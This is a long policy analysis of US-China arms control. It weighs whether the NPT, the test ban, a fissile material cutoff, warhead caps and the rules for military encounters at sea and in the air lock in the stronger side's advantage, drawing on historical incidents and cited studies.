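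A UN panel that reviewed the failure recommended relying more on inspectors employed directly by the UN. It told the Security Council that intelligence agencies should give inspectors information without getting any back, and that the monitoring system should serve no purpose beyond its mandate. Iraq's next inspectorate, UNMOVIC, followed much of this advice. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons in the months before March 2003, when the United States invaded anyway.

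Abuse is most likely when a stronger state is already considering force and controls the inspectors' equipment or raw data. A weaker state that can't inspect in return has little leverage to stop it. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, by contrast, an American government caught misusing inspections would have risked losing access to Soviet bases. Abuse does more damage when inspectors have broad access, which is why the treaty's quotas and site lists mattered.

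Any nuclear treaty between Washington and Beijing would probably look more like the INF Treaty than like the inspections in Iraq. But even equal inspection rights would be worth more to the United States, because the locations of American silos are already public, while China's mobile launchers depend on hiding. China could accept monitors at missile factory gates with much less risk, since counting missiles as they leave doesn't show where the army takes them.

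## Do the NPT, the test ban and a fissile material cutoff freeze the leaders' advantage?

Inspectors who learn nothing useful for an attack can still help the stronger side if the limits they enforce keep it ahead. China has had to judge whether three nuclear agreements have this effect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 settles which countries may have nuclear weapons, the test ban of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions, and a proposed "cutoff" treaty would end the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons.

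| Agreement | What it stops | What it leaves alone | Why a latecomer could see a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | More countries getting nuclear weapons | The size and quality of the five recognized arsenals | Five countries keep a legal monopoly |
| Test ban | All nuclear explosions | Warhead numbers, missiles, computer simulation | The United States had tested 1,030 times and the Soviet Union and Russia 715, against 46 for China |
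| Cutoff | New material for weapons | Existing stocks, in most versions | The United States and Russia have far more material already |

The test counts come from *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher 2019), a study of how Chinese policy developed. Other lists put China's total at 45 tests.

### "A big fraud"

China's suspicion of test bans goes back to the 1963 treaty that moved American, British and Soviet tests underground. China was about a year away from testing its first bomb, and Beijing saw the treaty as a move against China. That September, Premier Zhou Enlai told visiting Kenyan politicians that the three powers were trying to monopolize nuclear weapons and would be able to blackmail smaller countries, according to *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (Wilson Center, 1963). When China exploded its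 bomb in October 1964, its government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" in a statement archived by the Wilson Center (1964).

The suspicion had some basis. Gallagher writes that keeping the bomb from China was one of the earliest aims of American-Soviet arms control, and that the Kennedy administration considered preventive military action. The treaty would also have restricted China more than the countries that drafted it, which already knew how to test underground. But it didn't hold China back, because China didn't sign it and carried out its first test above ground.

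The People's Daily attacked the NPT in much the same terms in June 1968, in a commentary that Peking Review (1968) printed in English. It said the treaty bound other countries "hand and foot" while letting the United States and the Soviet Union produce and stockpile as many nuclear weapons as they liked, without even promising not to use them on countries that had none. It compared this to letting magistrates burn down houses while forbidding ordinary people to light a lamp.

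By then China was itself a nuclear power under the treaty, which recognizes the countries that had tested before 1967. The commentary's complaint about monopoly was therefore partly on behalf of other countries and partly about the two biggest arsenals, which the treaty did not cap. The commentary also accused Washington and Moscow of using promises of nuclear protection to enlist India and other neighbors against China.

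### Joining the monopoly

China made its terms more specific in 1982. If the superpowers halved their arsenals and stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, China would stop too and join talks on further cuts. Chinese diplomats called this "three stops and one reduction".

In August 1991 Premier Li Peng announced that China would join the NPT, and it joined the following year. The Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* reported that Li said the aim was to promote the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. China also had commercial reasons. Washington had made membership a condition for fully carrying out a 1985 agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation, and China's nuclear industry wanted the technology.

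Gallagher doubts that trade would have been enough. By 1992 Washington and Moscow had declared that a nuclear war could not be won, scrapped their intermediate-range missiles, agreed to large cuts in long-range weapons and withdrawn many short-range ones, including American nuclear artillery and bombs in South Korea. The superpowers seemed to Chinese officials to be moving toward China's view that nuclear weapons were useful only for retaliation. Chinese leaders had also begun to see the spread of nuclear weapons, particularly to India, more as a danger to China than as a blow against the superpowers.

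That last reason makes the NPT a poor test of the lock-in claim. China joined a treaty that preserved its lead over every country outside the group of five. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs now praises the treaty's "irreplaceable contribution" to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (*Statement on Nuclear Non-proliferation by Delegation of China*, 2025). A country can sincerely object to a freeze while it is behind and defend the same freeze once it benefits, but then its objection is about its position, not fairness.

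Some Chinese officials still objected to the NPT after China joined. The treaty ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members met to decide how long to extend it. Sha Zukang, who ran the Chinese delegation day to day, says in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016) that opponents of a permanent extension had won the debate in Beijing on the eve of the conference. They argued that it would let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons forever, and that China should support 25 years at most.

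Sha says he got the decision reversed by making three points. Many developing countries friendly to China were already sponsoring permanent extension. Other governments would take a 25-year limit as a sign that they could start preparing to build bombs. And the sponsors already had the majority they needed, so China would be opposing something that was going to happen anyway. Sha was speaking two decades later, gives himself the central role, and misdates China's accession by a year. If his account is broadly right, though, officials took the lock-in argument seriously but gave more weight to proliferation and China's standing among developing countries.

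### What the test ban cost China

The test ban is a better case because China was behind. According to Gallagher, China needed tests to develop smaller warheads with more explosive power for their weight, so that it could replace its liquid-fueled missiles in silos with solid-fueled ones on mobile launchers, which would be harder to destroy. It also wanted safer warheads and perhaps the ability to put several on one missile, as the other four powers could. A country that has done few tests also finds it harder to trust that a warhead will still work after small changes. Ten more tests each would have increased China's total by about 22 percent and America's by about 1 percent.

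Johnson (2013) notes in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* that China kept testing once or twice a year during the negotiations. France, which had stopped, resumed for six final tests. Foreign observers wondered whether China would drag out the talks until it had finished its tests.

In "Learning versus Adaptation" (1996), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether Chinese officials had come to value arms control for its own sake or had merely adapted their tactics. By Gallagher's summary, Johnston found that China now had a community of arms control specialists with ties to the foreign groups that had influenced Gorbachev. Johnston still expected officials to "free ride", cooperating enough to look good while the superpowers did the disarming. Using evidence up to the autumn of 1995, Johnston predicted that China would not accept a complete test ban in 1996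 if it stopped China from developing a more flexible force.

In the final year of the test ban negotiations, China gave up its demand for a joint pledge against using nuclear weapons first, dropped an exemption for "peaceful" explosions such as excavation, and compromised over monitoring. It signed the treaty on September 24, 1996, the day it opened for signature, and stopped testing without waiting for it to take effect. Chinese weapons specialists said that ending the test series early hurt China more than the ban hurt the other four powers.

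Gallagher argues that Chinese leaders accepted the ban because they judged that the superpowers had more or less met the terms of 1982, that China now owed a step of its own, and that it didn't need more tests to deter a nuclear attack. In this account, they had neither learned to think like Americans nor simply given way. The ban did freeze a gap in test data, but the gap mattered less to Beijing than American or Russian planners might have assumed, because a country that only wants to be able to retaliate can manage with much less test data than its opponent.

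Johnston's view isn't entirely refuted. China went on testing until the summer of 1996, so it may have given up only the tests it needed least, and the public record doesn't show how many more it had planned. Signing also improved China's reputation, which Johnston had said it wanted. Johnston's later book *Social States*, which covers 1980 to 2000, examines whether imitation, social pressure and persuasion can lead a government to cooperate against its material interests. Sha's account of the NPT debate fits the social pressure explanation rather well.

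The US Senate's rejection of the test ban in 1999 counts against the lock-in claim. The United States was the first country to sign the treaty, and Kimball (2010) later wrote in *Time for the Nuclear Test Ban* that the country had "neither the intention nor need" to test again, as one would expect if the treaty preserved its lead. But opponents in 1999 argued that the American arsenal needed the option of testing and that others might cheat. The vote suggests that most senators did not see the ban as a way to keep America ahead.

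China hasn't ratified the treaty either, and promised to do so as soon as the United States does. Without the ban, China might have gained less than one would expect from the test counts. The American law that halted US testing would have allowed it again if another country tested after September 1996, so more Chinese tests could have led the United States to resume its own, with far more money behind them. Washington has accused China of testing secretly in 2020. If the disputed accusation is true, China found the ban restrictive enough to risk being caught, but the seismic evidence is inconclusive.

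### The cutoff

In the interview with the Wilson Center, Sha said the test ban would limit the quality of nuclear weapons and the cutoff would limit their quantity. According to Sha, the five powers agreed in the mid-1990s to finish the test ban treaty and start at once on the cutoff.

In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum for such treaties, agreed on a mandate for talks on a fissile material cutoff, but the talks never started. About three years later Chinese diplomats complained that nothing had happened, in a statement published online by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. China then hardened its own terms. From 1999 it wanted the conference to negotiate a treaty against weapons in space at the same time, and the United States refused. In 2003 China said it would accept discussions on space instead of negotiations, but the cutoff talks still did not begin.

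The demand makes sense given the lock-in claim. After a cutoff, China would run out of material for new warheads, while American missile defenses, some perhaps in orbit, could keep growing. A cutoff that leaves defenses unrestricted could therefore turn a tolerable gap into a dangerous one.

A cutoff would also constrain China more today than when it first supported one. Wu estimated in 2013 that China's fissile material would make at most 640 warheads. China now has about 620, so reaching the 1,000 that the Pentagon expects by 2030 would probably take new material. The United States and Russia could reuse the plutonium in their retired warheads.

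China nevertheless still officially supports the cutoff. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* notes that the 2025 white paper calls for negotiations to continue. This support commits China to little for now, because Pakistan has been blocking the talks, arguing that a cutoff would lock in India's larger stock. The other four recognized nuclear powers have all announced that they no longer make material for weapons, and China could show that its support is sincere by doing the same.

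### Did any of this bind China?

In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* (1996), Johnston estimated that China could make its nuclear force two or three times larger. Whether it did would depend on its nuclear doctrine, its resources, its arms control commitments and American policy. China had still not expanded that much by 2020. It then roughly tripled its stockpile in a few years. Its treaty commitments did not change, so they can't have been what was holding the number down.

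As a result, the gap with the United States shrank. Hiim and Trøan put the US stockpile in 2021 at about 3,800 warheads and China's in the low 200s, a ratio of around 17 to one. The ratio is now about six to one. Over the same period, China also completed a triad of nuclear missiles that can be launched from land, sea and air, which it displayed at a parade in September 2025.

This counts against the claim that the NPT and the test ban froze the overall balance. It is weaker evidence about warhead quality, where the ban may still be slowing China down in ways that no outsider can see. It also doesn't test the strongest version of the claim, because neither treaty limits the number of weapons. China joined agreements that let its arsenal grow but refused the kind that would cap it, such as the three-way limit that the first Trump administration proposed. Like the buildup itself, this record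 is equally consistent with China sincerely believing the lock-in claim and with China using it as a pretext.

### What a cap would do

A limit on numbers also restricts the leader, and China has benefited from New START without signing it. The treaty held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. (SIPRI's count of deployed American weapons is higher, partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.) China built its new silos while that limit was in force. Johnston's phrase "free ride" describes this period better than it described 1996.

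Since New START expired in February 2026, the United States has been legally free to deploy more warheads. About 2,000 of its roughly 3,700 usable warheads are in storage. It could not load all of them quickly, but loading 640 would be enough to aim two at each of China's 320 new silos without taking any from Russian targets. China would then have to build more missiles, hide them better or rely on launching before the American warheads landed. With a verified cap, China would not face that choice. Such a cap helps the weaker side most when the stronger side has a large reserve ready to use, as the United States does now.

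Whether a cap also preserves the leader's advantage depends on how negotiators write it. Take the present stockpiles of about 3,700 and 620.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop where they are | 3,700 | 620 | 6 to 1 |
| Both cut by half | 1,850 | 310 | 6 to 1 |
| Both cut 500 | 3,200 | 120 | 27 to 1 |
| The United States cuts 2,000 and China stops | 1,700 | 620 | 2.7 to 1 |
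| Both stay under 1,000 | up to 1,000 | up to 1,000 | 1 to 1 |

Cutting the same number of warheads from each side would be a disaster for China. Cutting the same percentage would keep the ratio but leave China with a force small enough for hiding places to matter again. An equal ceiling would close the gap and leave China room to grow. All five rules are "mutual limits", but only the first three fit the Chinese complaint. The fourth is the condition that President Trump says China has set.

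Washington has no obvious reason to accept a ceiling that would require cuts only from the United States. In *Engaging China in Nuclear Arms Control* (2014), the Russian arms control specialist Arbatov looked for a ceiling that neither side would have to make cuts to reach. He agreed that China would never sign a treaty enshrining American superiority, and suggested equal ceilings of 400 to 500 on land-based missiles of all but the shortest ranges. The United States could have kept most or all of its 420 to 450 Minuteman missiles, and China most or all of an estimated 480. The treaty would not have covered submarines and bombers. America was far ahead in both, but China would have had the legal right to catch up, so the treaty wouldn't have made China's inferiority official. Arbatov thought China would also want limits on American missile defenses and long-range conventional weapons.

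The same limit of 500 would now force China to cut while the United States kept everything. China has built 320 silos since then and has more intercontinental missile launchers than the United States, in addition to its shorter-range missiles. The military textbook's advice to build first and negotiate later has worked in one respect, since China would enter talks about land-based missiles as the leader. If China demanded equality, American negotiators could reasonably ask for it in land-based missiles as well.

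### The Shenzhen declaration

On November 19, 2026, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their four-point statement. The first three points concern the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders repeat the 1985 formula that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date, agenda or limit.

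*Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Xi called nuclear weapons a "Sword of Damocles" that the world should ban and destroy over time. The Arms Control Association pointed out that he left out China's old demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. A year earlier, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) still called for "drastic and substantive reductions" by the countries with the largest arsenals.

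Xi may have left the demand out because it was irrelevant to what the three had agreed. Talks about avoiding accidents and misjudgments don't limit anyone's arsenal, so they can't lock in a lead, and China concedes nothing by joining them before others have cut their arsenals. Xi was also hosting the meeting and may not have wanted to lecture his guests. Trump's remark that morning about 2,000 American weapons suggests that China was still making the demand in private and now specified a number.

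The agreement to talk about risk may be the larger change. The 2025 white paper scorned such talks, accusing unnamed countries of "inciting confrontation and creating crises while calling for the reduction of nuclear risks". The change fits Wu's expectation that China would do more to reassure others once it trusted its second-strike force.

The last attempt at bilateral talks gives reason for caution. American and Chinese officials met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but Beijing then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, not because of warhead ratios or inspections.

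## Do encounter rules at sea and in the air make US surveillance of China safer?

American ships and aircraft regularly collect intelligence near China, while Chinese forces rarely operate near the United States, so rules that prevent collisions mostly protect American missions. If the rules make these missions safer, they should also lead Washington to order more missions. The two militaries have had agreements on encounters since 1998, so this prediction can be checked against the record.

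### The legal dispute

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a country has sovereignty over its territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. In its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, the country has special rights over fish, oil and other resources. The United States and most other countries say these rights don't let it regulate foreign military activity in the zone. China and about two dozen others say it can, according to International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022), a study of US-Chinese crisis management. The United States never joined the convention but follows most of it as customary law.

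The legal gap between the United States and China has narrowed as Chinese forces have become more active in other countries' exclusive economic zones. Chinese experts now tend to object to US surveillance on security and political grounds, and Chinese law doesn't explicitly ban foreign military activity in China's zone. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, a US National Defense University study (Redden and Saunders 2012), concluded that both governments use the legal arguments as tools in a political and military dispute. A court ruling would probably not end the dispute, because China would dislike the flights even if it accepted that they were legal.

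### Two incidents near Hainan

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off Hainan, a large island in southern China. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on the island without permission. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. Each government blamed the other, and they settled the crisis without agreeing on who had caused the collision. The United States wrote that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for entering Chinese airspace without verbal clearance, but it didn't apologize for the collision.

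On March 8, 2009, five Chinese vessels harassed the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship that was towing an underwater listening array about 75 miles south of Hainan. Two cargo ships passed close behind it, trying to snag the cable, then stopped in front of it and forced it to halt. China bases nuclear missile submarines on Hainan, so such an array could help the United States find part of China's second-strike force. A rule that protected the ship would also protect its search for submarines, so the safer-operations claim and the exposure claim overlap here.

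### What the rules require

Three agreements cover encounters between US and Chinese ships and aircraft. The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998 and the Rules of Behavior in 2014, and added an annex on aircraft to the Rules in 2015. Twenty-one navies agreed to the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014.

| Agreement | What it requires | What it leaves out |
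|---|---|---|
| Consultative agreement, 1998 | Regular meetings to discuss safety at sea and in the air | Detailed rules of conduct |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters, 2014 | Safety procedures, communications and basic maneuvers for naval ships and aircraft | Legal force, coast guards, civilian vessels |
| Rules of Behavior, 2014–15 | Safe distance, active communication, no reckless maneuvers or simulated attacks | Legal force, a fixed minimum distance, territorial seas |

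None of these rules limits how many surveillance missions a country may conduct or where they may fly or sail. Each also leaves commanders plenty of room for judgment. The 2015 annex asks military aircraft to follow civil aviation procedures only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". A "safe distance" also depends on circumstances. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, told International Crisis Group that a fast, close pass can be safe with an experienced pilot and dangerous with a new one.

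Experts on both sides agree that the Rules of Behavior don't apply in territorial seas, but the two governments disagree about where China's territorial seas are. In September 2018 a Chinese warship came within 41 meters of an American destroyer near Gaven Reef in the South China Sea. China claims the waters around the reef and the United States rejects the claim, so the two couldn't agree on whether the rules applied. When the 21 navies adopted their code, a Chinese officer said in gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* that it would not influence the disputes in the South and East China Seas.

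### Why China might prefer some danger

Chinese spokespeople say the danger comes from the American presence itself. After December 2021 talks under the 1998 agreement, Tan Kefei of the defense ministry called American reconnaissance, exercises and "provocative activities" the source of the risks (Sputnik, 2021). An unnamed Chinese analyst told International Crisis Group, "Don't come, and then it will be safe". On this view, safety rules burden the wrong side, because they require Chinese pilots to keep their distance while allowing American flights to continue.

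Zhou Bo, who compared military disclosure to a confession, has also complained in an essay that the Americans want China to "ensure their so-called 'security' when they challenge China". David Santoro of the Pacific Forum quotes the essay in Asia Times. In March 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, said that American "guardrails" amounted to a demand that China not respond when attacked, according to Asia Society's *Beijing's rejection of "guardrails" in relations with the United States*.

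The prediction that encounter rules will bring more American missions comes mainly from people describing Chinese thinking. A Chinese expert told International Crisis Group in 2021 that Beijing worried that very clear safety commitments could make American forces less restrained. Amanda Hsiao, the group's China analyst, wrote in *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* (Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow) that Beijing believes lower risk would make it easier for the US military to increase its presence. Kurt Campbell, deputy secretary of state under President Biden, wrote in *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that Beijing sees a code of conduct as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for American operations.

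Freeman and McFarland (2026) say in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that Chinese leaders see hotlines and similar measures as seat belts that embolden a reckless driver. They present this as a summary of expert assessments and quote no Chinese official using the image. In 2018, Singapore's defense minister, Ng Eng Hen, instead compared non-binding rules to seat belts to argue that they are worth having even though they don't protect completely, according to the South China Morning Post's *Non-binding deals to avoid clashes in air and at sea*.

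Danger should discourage surveillance missions if safety encourages them. Redden and Saunders concluded that China harasses American ships and planes to raise the costs and risks of surveillance, and Doshi (2020) also describes dangerous intercepts as a way to deter it. A fighter that cuts in front of a reconnaissance plane warns Washington without firing a shot, because both governments know that a collision could start a crisis. The warning works only if there is a real chance of an accident, and a clear, well-observed rule would remove most of that chance. The Chinese pilot runs the same risk, and one died in the 2001 collision.

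Whether an encounter rule leaves China better off depends on how many more surveillance missions Washington flies in response. Suppose American planes fly 1,000 missions a year and one in 25,000 ends in a collision, or one collision every 25 years. A rule that halves the risk per mission makes that one every 50 years. If Washington then flies 1,200 missions a year, a collision happens about every 42 years, so China has fewer accidents but faces 20 percent more surveillance. If Washington doubles its flights, China faces twice the surveillance and has no fewer accidents.

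### Did the danger keep American forces away?

The United States quietly resumed surveillance flights off China a month or so after the EP-3 collision, according to a May 2001 CNN report cited in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012). The collision should have discouraged American flights more than anything else in this record, because it caused a humiliating crisis for the United States and China kept the plane for three months.

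Dangerous encounters evidently didn't stop American surveillance at sea either. A Chinese frigate ordered the survey ship USNS Bowditch out of China's EEZ in March 2001, but by September 2002 the ship had returned and been confronted again. Two months after the Impeccable incident, Chinese fishing boats came within 90 feet of another surveillance ship, the USNS Victorious, in the Yellow Sea.

Fear of a collision might still have kept the number of missions down. Redden and Saunders suggest that Washington could link the frequency of its surveillance to Chinese concessions elsewhere, so military need alone doesn't determine the number. But American officials who had cut flights out of this fear would have had little reason to announce it, since that would have told China that its intercepts were working.

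### Did the rules bring more flights?

American missions near China became more frequent before any encounter rules existed. Campbell writes that US submarines and reconnaissance flights came close to the mainland more often after the Cold War, when American forces could operate there with relative impunity. Chinese officials were already complaining about the flights around 1994, four years before the consultative agreement.

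The timing of a later increase does fit the prediction. The United States stepped up its military activity in the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait under the first Trump administration, which took office a little over a year after the air annex. According to International Crisis Group, though, Washington did this to deter what it saw as Chinese attempts to undermine the regional order. China was also expanding its own military presence there, which gave American commanders more to watch.

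Chinese counts of US missions can't show which of these explanations is right. The South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative (SCSPI), a think tank in Beijing, publishes yearly reports on US military activity in the South China Sea. The reports that International Crisis Group cites cover 2020 and 2021, long after the rules took effect, so they can't be used to compare US activity before and after the rules. SCSPI also calls them "incomplete".

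According to International Crisis Group, the United States wants safer encounters so that its forces can operate in a more predictable environment. Chinese analysts are therefore right that the rules are meant to help American forces keep operating near China, but the evidence that the rules have led to more operations is weak.

### Did the rules make the flights safer?

In October 2023 Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for the region, said that China had carried out more than 180 risky intercepts of US aircraft since the fall of 2021. Garamone's *U.S. Accuses China of Conducting 'Centralized, Concerted' Campaign of Harassment of Aircraft* reports that he counted cases in which Chinese pilots performed reckless maneuvers, fired flares, released chaff (strips that confuse radar), or approached too fast or too close. Admiral John Aquilino, then the US commander in the region,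 described a fighter flying 15 feet from a wing for 45 minutes.

| Period | American count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to late 2018 | 18 | "Unsafe and/or unprofessional" encounters with Chinese forces in the Pacific |
| March to May 2020 | 9 | "Concerning" incidents between US and Chinese aircraft |
| Fall 2021 to October 2023 | Over 180 | Risky intercepts of US aircraft |
| Fall 2021 to October 2023 | Nearly 300 | Risky intercepts of US, allied and partner aircraft |

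The rows use different definitions, so they don't form a single trend. Ratner made one direct comparison, saying there had been more such incidents in two years than in the previous decade. That implies the average rose from fewer than 18 a year to about 90, so risky intercepts became at least five times as frequent.

These counts come from the American side. Chinese pilots would probably judge some of the encounters differently, and International Crisis Group notes that the vague rules also let American officials call Chinese flying unsafe for political reasons. But the Pentagon released footage of some of the intercepts, including one in which a Chinese fighter crossed 100 yards in front of an American plane. It also acknowledged that the vast majority of military encounters around the world are safe, including many between American and Chinese forces.

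The Rules of Behavior were in force through both calm and dangerous periods. *Flying the Unfriendly Skies* (Cheng 2016) describes how a Chinese fighter reportedly came within 100 feet of an American reconnaissance plane in June 2016, nine months after the air annex. It was the second unsafe approach in a month. A year later, Asia Times quoted an American official who said Chinese pilots had been "on pretty good behavior" compared with Russians and Iranians, though they had just made another bad intercept. Unsafe intercepts then surged from 2021 to 2023.

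The surge in risky intercepts began before the talks broke down. Intercepts were already increasing when officers met under the 1998 agreement in December 2021. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks. The two main examples of recent near misses in Campbell's 2025 article both happened before the agreement, so encounters may have become less dangerous since. In June 2023 a Chinese warship cut 150 yards in front of the destroyer USS Chung-Hoon, and that October a fighter flew within ten feet of an American B-52 bomber at night. But Washington still said the April 2025 talks aimed to reduce "unsafe and unprofessional" Chinese actions, according to Marine Link's *US, Chinese Military Officials Discuss Safety* (2025).

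The most likely explanation for these swings is that Chinese leaders decide how dangerous the encounters will be and can change that decision without changing any rule. The rules give pilots a common procedure to follow when their superiors want calm. Redden and Saunders reached a similar conclusion in 2012, before the newer rules existed. They found the existing protocols adequate and blamed the incidents on China's willingness to selectively ignore those protocols.

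### When China wanted reassurance

Safety measures have helped China too. In autumn 2020, many people in Beijing believed that President Trump might attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea to improve his chances of re-election. American defense officials used their channels to the Chinese military to say that no attack was coming, and China's defense ministry then publicly dismissed the rumors. Santoro writes that Chinese officials had sought this reassurance.

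In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed American territory, the Chinese defense minister refused a call from the US defense secretary. Freeman and McFarland explain the contrast with 2020 by what each side feared. In 2020 China thought an attack might be imminent, while in 2023 Washington wanted to calm things down. A hotline can evidently serve the weaker side well when that side fears an attack. The claim that encounter rules make US surveillance safer fits the routine case, in which American planes are flying near China and Beijing would rather their crews felt uneasy.

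### The American-Soviet agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in the 1960s, when their ships bumped each other and Soviet planes flew low over American carriers. On May 25, 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes by the USS Essex, killing the crew. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on May 25, 1972.

The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and avoid simulated attacks. A ship watching another had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and could not endanger or embarrass the ship it was watching. The two navies thus accepted surveillance as a normal activity, provided it was done safely and courteously. Chinese critics object that the newer rules also make surveillance normal. According to Pedrozo, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years.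 In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War without a serious incident.

Both sides gained from the deal because both navies operated far from home. Soviet ships patrolled off the American east and west coasts, and Moscow was building a submarine base in Cuba. Redden and Saunders also attribute the deal to fear that an incident could escalate and to the general improvement in relations in the early 1970s. They judged in 2012 that none of these three conditions was strong enough between the United States and China, but that this could change within 10 to 15 years.

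Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal militarily, while China is weaker than the United States and so can't act as freely in negotiating crisis measures. The balance of power can't be the whole explanation, though, because the US-Soviet agreement was least effective close to the Soviet coast. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its territorial sea. The Soviet Union was the United States' nuclear equal by then, but like China it was defending waters near home against a foreign navy that claimed a legal right to be there.

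### The case against a new agreement

If encounter rules plainly favored the stronger side, American officers should have been eager for more of them. Many weren't. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, said in 2011 that the international collision rules were adequate and that a special agreement with China was unnecessary. Pedrozo, a retired navy captain who worked at the Pentagon during the negotiation of the 1998 agreement, gave six reasons to reject a Chinese version of the 1972 accord:

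- The Chinese navy wasn't a global force, and the agreement would treat it as an equal.
- The two countries read the law of the sea in opposite ways.
- A deal between navies wouldn't cover the civilian agencies and fishing boats that did most of the harassing.
- A Cold War agreement would suggest a Cold War relationship.
- China's record of broken promises made it a poor partner.
- Existing international rules already covered the problem.

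Pedrozo's first reason was that he thought an agreement would raise the Chinese navy's prestige and help it win a larger share of the defense budget. This reverses the Chinese complaint, because the weaker side would gain more. The worry was reasonable in 2012, when the United States had 11 aircraft carriers and China had none in service. China now has three, and its navy no longer needs an agreement with the United States for prestige.

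The point about civilian vessels has held up better. Only one of the five vessels that harassed the Impeccable belonged to the Chinese navy, so a navy-to-navy agreement wouldn't have applied to the other four. China could sign such an agreement, have its warships follow it, and leave the harassment to civilian vessels.

American reluctance to accept a new agreement only somewhat weakens the claim that encounter rules are an American tool. Pedrozo and Roughead wanted Chinese ships to obey the existing collision rules. If China had done so, US missions would have been safer without the United States conceding equal status, so opposing a new agreement was compatible with wanting safer missions. By 2014 Washington had decided that a non-binding bilateral text was worth having.

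### China's own distant operations

China now has more use for the rules than it did in 2001. Chinese warships regularly sail outside Asia, where they can meet American ships on equal terms. Doshi argued in 2020 that this gives both countries the same interest in managing risk there. In April 2021 China's defense ministry complained that an American destroyer had "seriously obstructed" a Chinese aircraft carrier group and endangered both sides. SCSPI's *The Real Risks of Military Encounters Between China and the U.S* lists each side's reconnaissance of the other's live-fire drills as a dangerous kind of encounter. China therefore benefits from a rule that requires others to keep their distance.

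The claim that the rules make operations safer therefore depends on location as well as on the balance of power. Near the Chinese coast, the rules still mainly protect American missions. Farther out they protect both navies, and they would protect a Chinese intelligence ship off Hawaii from American harassment. Some Chinese specialists want more such rules. *Safety Valve Needed for Crisis Management* (Zhang 2025), by Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, argues for better crisis mechanisms.

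US and Chinese officers met under the 1998 agreement in Honolulu on May 28 and 29, 2026, two weeks after President Trump's visit to China. Reuters' *Chinese and US militaries met in Hawaii, stressed communication, Chinese navy says* (2026) reports that they reviewed how both sides had carried out the Rules of Behavior and agreed that better communication could reduce miscalculation and make frontline troops more professional. In its statement, the Chinese side also opposed close-in reconnaissance and "harassment" of China. China Daily's *To show its sincerity for talks, US should rein in its allies* (2026) blamed continued tension partly on Dutch and Canadian warships that had sailed near China in the days before.

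The next meeting took place in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) and China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reported another review of the rules but did not mention reconnaissance. The meeting overlapped with the Shenzhen summit, so Chinese officials may only have wanted to avoid a quarrel that week.

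## Has China become more open as it has grown stronger?

As its navy has grown, China has had more use for rules on military encounters far from home. If China was secretive because it was weak, it should also have become more open as it grew stronger.

### Display as deterrence

Kardon thought in 2010 that the change had begun. Chinese writers had mostly described military reviews, joint exercises and visits meant to show strength as something that bullying powers did, but the 2005 English edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* listed them as ways to deter an enemy. In January 2010, China publicized a missile interception test as an example of its openness. That July, Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, ran an editorial about Chinese naval exercises headlined "Transparent drills add edge to deterrence".

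Some writers wanted openness for the sake of the Chinese public. Luo Yuan, the general who had tied openness to the international situation, said in 2009 that people had a right to know how their government spent money on the military, and that learning about the military's achievements would make them more patriotic. The next year an essayist writing as Liu Xiao complained that foreign officials and journalists saw more of the armed forces than ordinary Chinese did. Kardon read the essay as a bid for public support while the defense budget was growing more slowly.

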